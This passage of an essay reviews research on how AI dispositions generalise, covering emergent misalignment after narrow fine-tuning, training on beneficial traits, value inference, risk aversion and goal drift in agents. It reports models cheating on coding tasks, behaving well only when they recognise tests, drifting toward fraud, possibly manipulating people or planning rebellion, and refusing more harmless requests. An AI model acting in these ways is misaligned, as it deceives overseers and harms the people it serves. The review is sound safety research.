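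In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is less mysterious. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activity as it processed each question and compared this with its activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more evil answers to the questions that had been closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

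When Li and colleagues rewrote the same training data as code instead of advice, it produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. The role-playing models showed no link between distance and evilness, which Li and colleagues consider evidence against the persona explanation. It is good evidence against a complete change of character, but a persona that a model learns in training could still be stronger in familiar settings.

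If Li and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment may be less broad than it looks. Medicine and finance are different subjects to us, but a model may represent requests for medical and financial advice in much the same way. Bad answers to both would then be closer to one result than two, as with the custom that lasted three centuries under a single ruling family. The same applies to good behaviour, so we can't tell how broadly a value generalises by counting the subjects in which a model shows it.

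### Learning honesty from health conversations

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They wrote realistic conversations in which behaving well was hard, and rewarded a model for showing 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user wants to publish a health article that relies on a study nobody can find. A good answer admits that the study can't be verified and offers only claims the user could defend.

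These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. Another model had the same amount of training without them. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three of the losses.

In one experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones about cheating on coding tasks and deceptive reasoning. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, whose training on the traits excluded health and science, improved on health evaluations.

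The rewards mattered as well as the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the 10 evaluations they checked.

The good behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt to give bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, but lowered the other model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models improved by a similar amount when prompted to be careful and helpful, so the training hadn't simply made the other model ignore instructions.

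Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the kind of training that can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far the models' scores fell.

| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
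| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at giving medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. The traits may have protected the first model, or any long period of reinforcement learning might have made its behaviour harder to change.

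The model also refused more requests, with refusals rising from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. This doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused. But someone with a harmless question may not consider the extra refusals beneficial.

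The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well only during them. To check, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations. The model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. This suggests the improvement isn't limited to artificial tests. But the average gain across all the evaluations was larger, at 9.1 points, and recognizing tests may have contributed to that.

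Two of the traits closely resemble the values in the Time × Scope formula. "Universalizable fairness" means applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped places, and "option-preserving patience" means taking account of delayed effects and keeping future choices open. The researchers trained all 15 traits together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, or whether these two spread further than the others, which would support the case for wide values. The results do show that a small amount of well-chosen training can make a model better in many situations the training didn't include.

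### A considerate doctor or a family doctor

Training on good examples can still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI assistant sees that you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and that they are all family doctors. You might care about making your own decisions, or you might just like family doctors. To find out which lesson the assistant learned, we could have it choose for you between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

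The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests models in this way. Each model reads up to 40 examples in which a user chooses between two AI assistants. The user might, for example, always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is just. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is just.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 chose the option that matched the deeper value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and seeing more examples made almost no difference. When models reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 25%, partly because they often focused on the superficial features. An explicit instruction to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

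The models could usually recognize the values in a choice when the researchers told them which ones to look for, but they had trouble working out which value lay behind a series of choices. In the examples, the value and the writing style predict the user's choices equally well, so a model that follows the style has made a guess that is consistent with them. Most people would still find that guess strange, since we expect someone to care more about avoiding harm than about formal writing.

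Values with a wide scope had only a modest advantage. Models followed universalism, which includes concern for all people, 42% of the time, but followed tradition 51% of the time. The test also measures what a model infers about somebody else's values. A model could infer these poorly and still behave well, or infer them well and use what it learns to manipulate people.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some versions of the model lost points for betraying a partner who had just cooperated, and others gained points according to the two players' combined payoff. Some of the moral strategies the model learned carried over to other simple games.

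The choice of new games matters because in Maya and Tom's game, helping produces the highest combined payoff, so "help" and "do what is best for both of us" lead to the same action. If Maya and Tom meet at a narrow doorway, they do best when one goes through and the other waits. If both wait, nobody gets through. An agent that has only learned to be helpful may get stuck there, while one that has learned to care about the combined payoff has a reason to work out who should go.

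### Caution at very high stakes

Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by making them risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a small, certain gain to a gamble on a larger one. Even a misaligned system might then cooperate with people for a modest reward rather than risk everything on a rebellion. But developers can only train these systems on small stakes, while the choice to rebel might involve control of the whole world.

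In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make cautious choices when the stakes were low, then raised the stakes by up to 98 orders of magnitude. The model chose a safe option called "Cooperate" about 2% of the time before training and 46% to 67% of the time after, depending on the training method. Its caution about one resource also partly carried over to others, such as computing time and lives saved.

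The learned preference generalized impressively far, but it does not guarantee consistently safe choices. If a system independently chose the safe option 65% of the time, it would choose safely ten times in a row only about 1% of the time.

The test is necessary because two kinds of caution can look the same at low stakes. Suppose one agent values an amount of money x at √x, and another values it at 1 − e^(−0.01x). Both would rather have $40 for certain than a 50% chance of $100, but both would take the gamble if the certain amount were only $10. If the amounts in that last choice are multiplied by 1,000, the agents must choose between $10,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $100,000. The first agent still gambles, because it values the certain amount at 100 and the gamble at 158. The second takes the certain $10,000, because it values that at almost 1 and the gamble at only 0.5. Like the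 agents in CoinRun, these two can behave alike throughout training and very differently afterwards.

Risk aversion would be useful partly because it can reduce harm even when a system has bad goals. It wouldn't correct those goals, just as a burglar's fear of dogs makes him less harmful but doesn't stop him from wanting to steal.

### Long tasks and inherited mistakes

A goal can also change during a task. In 2025, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue something else. Every model drifted at least a little, though the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process).

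*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a stock-trading simulation where their goal was to maximize a hedge fund's profits. The models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often continued in the same direction.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that drift is hard to catch because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". Checking the work at the end may reveal the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of effort. The researchers therefore trained a second agent to watch the first one and correct drift during the task.

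Long tests find faults that short ones miss. If an agent has a 1% chance of drifting from its goal at each step and never recovers, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without drifting, but only a 13% chance of completing 200. A goal that lasts longer deserves more trust in this respect, since the agent is more likely to keep pursuing it.

But *Inherited Goal Drift* also points out a danger in agents that don't drift. An agent that forgets its purpose after an hour would struggle to carry out a month-long plan to deceive people. Greater persistence would make a good agent more useful and a deceptive one more dangerous. The hedge fund's goal was simply to make money, which an agent could pursue faithfully through investments or fraud.

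### Are good dispositions easier to learn?

A disposition that appears in many situations makes a system easier to predict, but it can be reliable without being good, like the gang's code of silence. For example, someone who knows that a model lies about medicine, money and code has good reason not to believe what it says about the law.

A defender of robust values could argue that good dispositions are easier to learn coherently. An honest person can follow one rule with everyone, while a liar has to remember what they told each person. If bad dispositions tend to become inconsistent as a model learns about more situations, then a disposition that stays consistent is more likely to be good. In the earlier formula, bad dispositions would have a lower pass rate. If 80% of good dispositions and 40% of bad ones spread broadly, and the two kinds were equally common initially, a broad disposition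 would have a 67% chance of being good.

There is some evidence that different kinds of good behaviour are connected. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found that models which did better on one tended to do slightly better on others. The average correlation was only 0.11, but this was higher than they would expect by chance. The correlation shrank but remained after they adjusted for the models' general ability. All the models came from one company, which may have improved several kinds of behaviour at the same time.

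If honesty, caution and respect for people depend partly on the same features of a model, training that damages one may damage the others. Emergent misalignment looks like an example. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, argue that it is easier to make a model broadly misaligned than misaligned only on a particular task. This counts against the idea that bad dispositions break down when they extend to more situations. "Harm the person you are talking to" is as simple a rule as "help the person you are talking to", and a model can follow either without keeping track of different stories.

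Other results favour the defender. After training only on insecure code, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues also cite experiments in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a small amount of harmless training made a misaligned model much less misaligned, even when that training was on a different subject.

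However, GPT-4o had a great deal of training in good behaviour before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. It may have resisted the change because its earlier habits were good, or just because they were well established. In one comparison by Betley and colleagues, a model without this earlier training gave misaligned answers more often than one that had it, which suggests that the training provides some of the resistance. Bad habits can also persist, as in earlier work cited by Jagadeesh and colleagues, where misalignment survived training meant to remove it. They warn that researchers should prevent harmful personas from becoming entrenched.

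A fairer test would take two copies of a model with no earlier training in either direction, train one on good examples and the other on an equal number of equally varied bad ones, and then try to reverse the effects. If the good behaviour spread further and lasted longer, there would be a real argument for trusting values that hold more broadly. But that argument would apply only to dispositions that had received equal training. A government could instead reward obedience in every conversation, and the model might become very consistently obedient.
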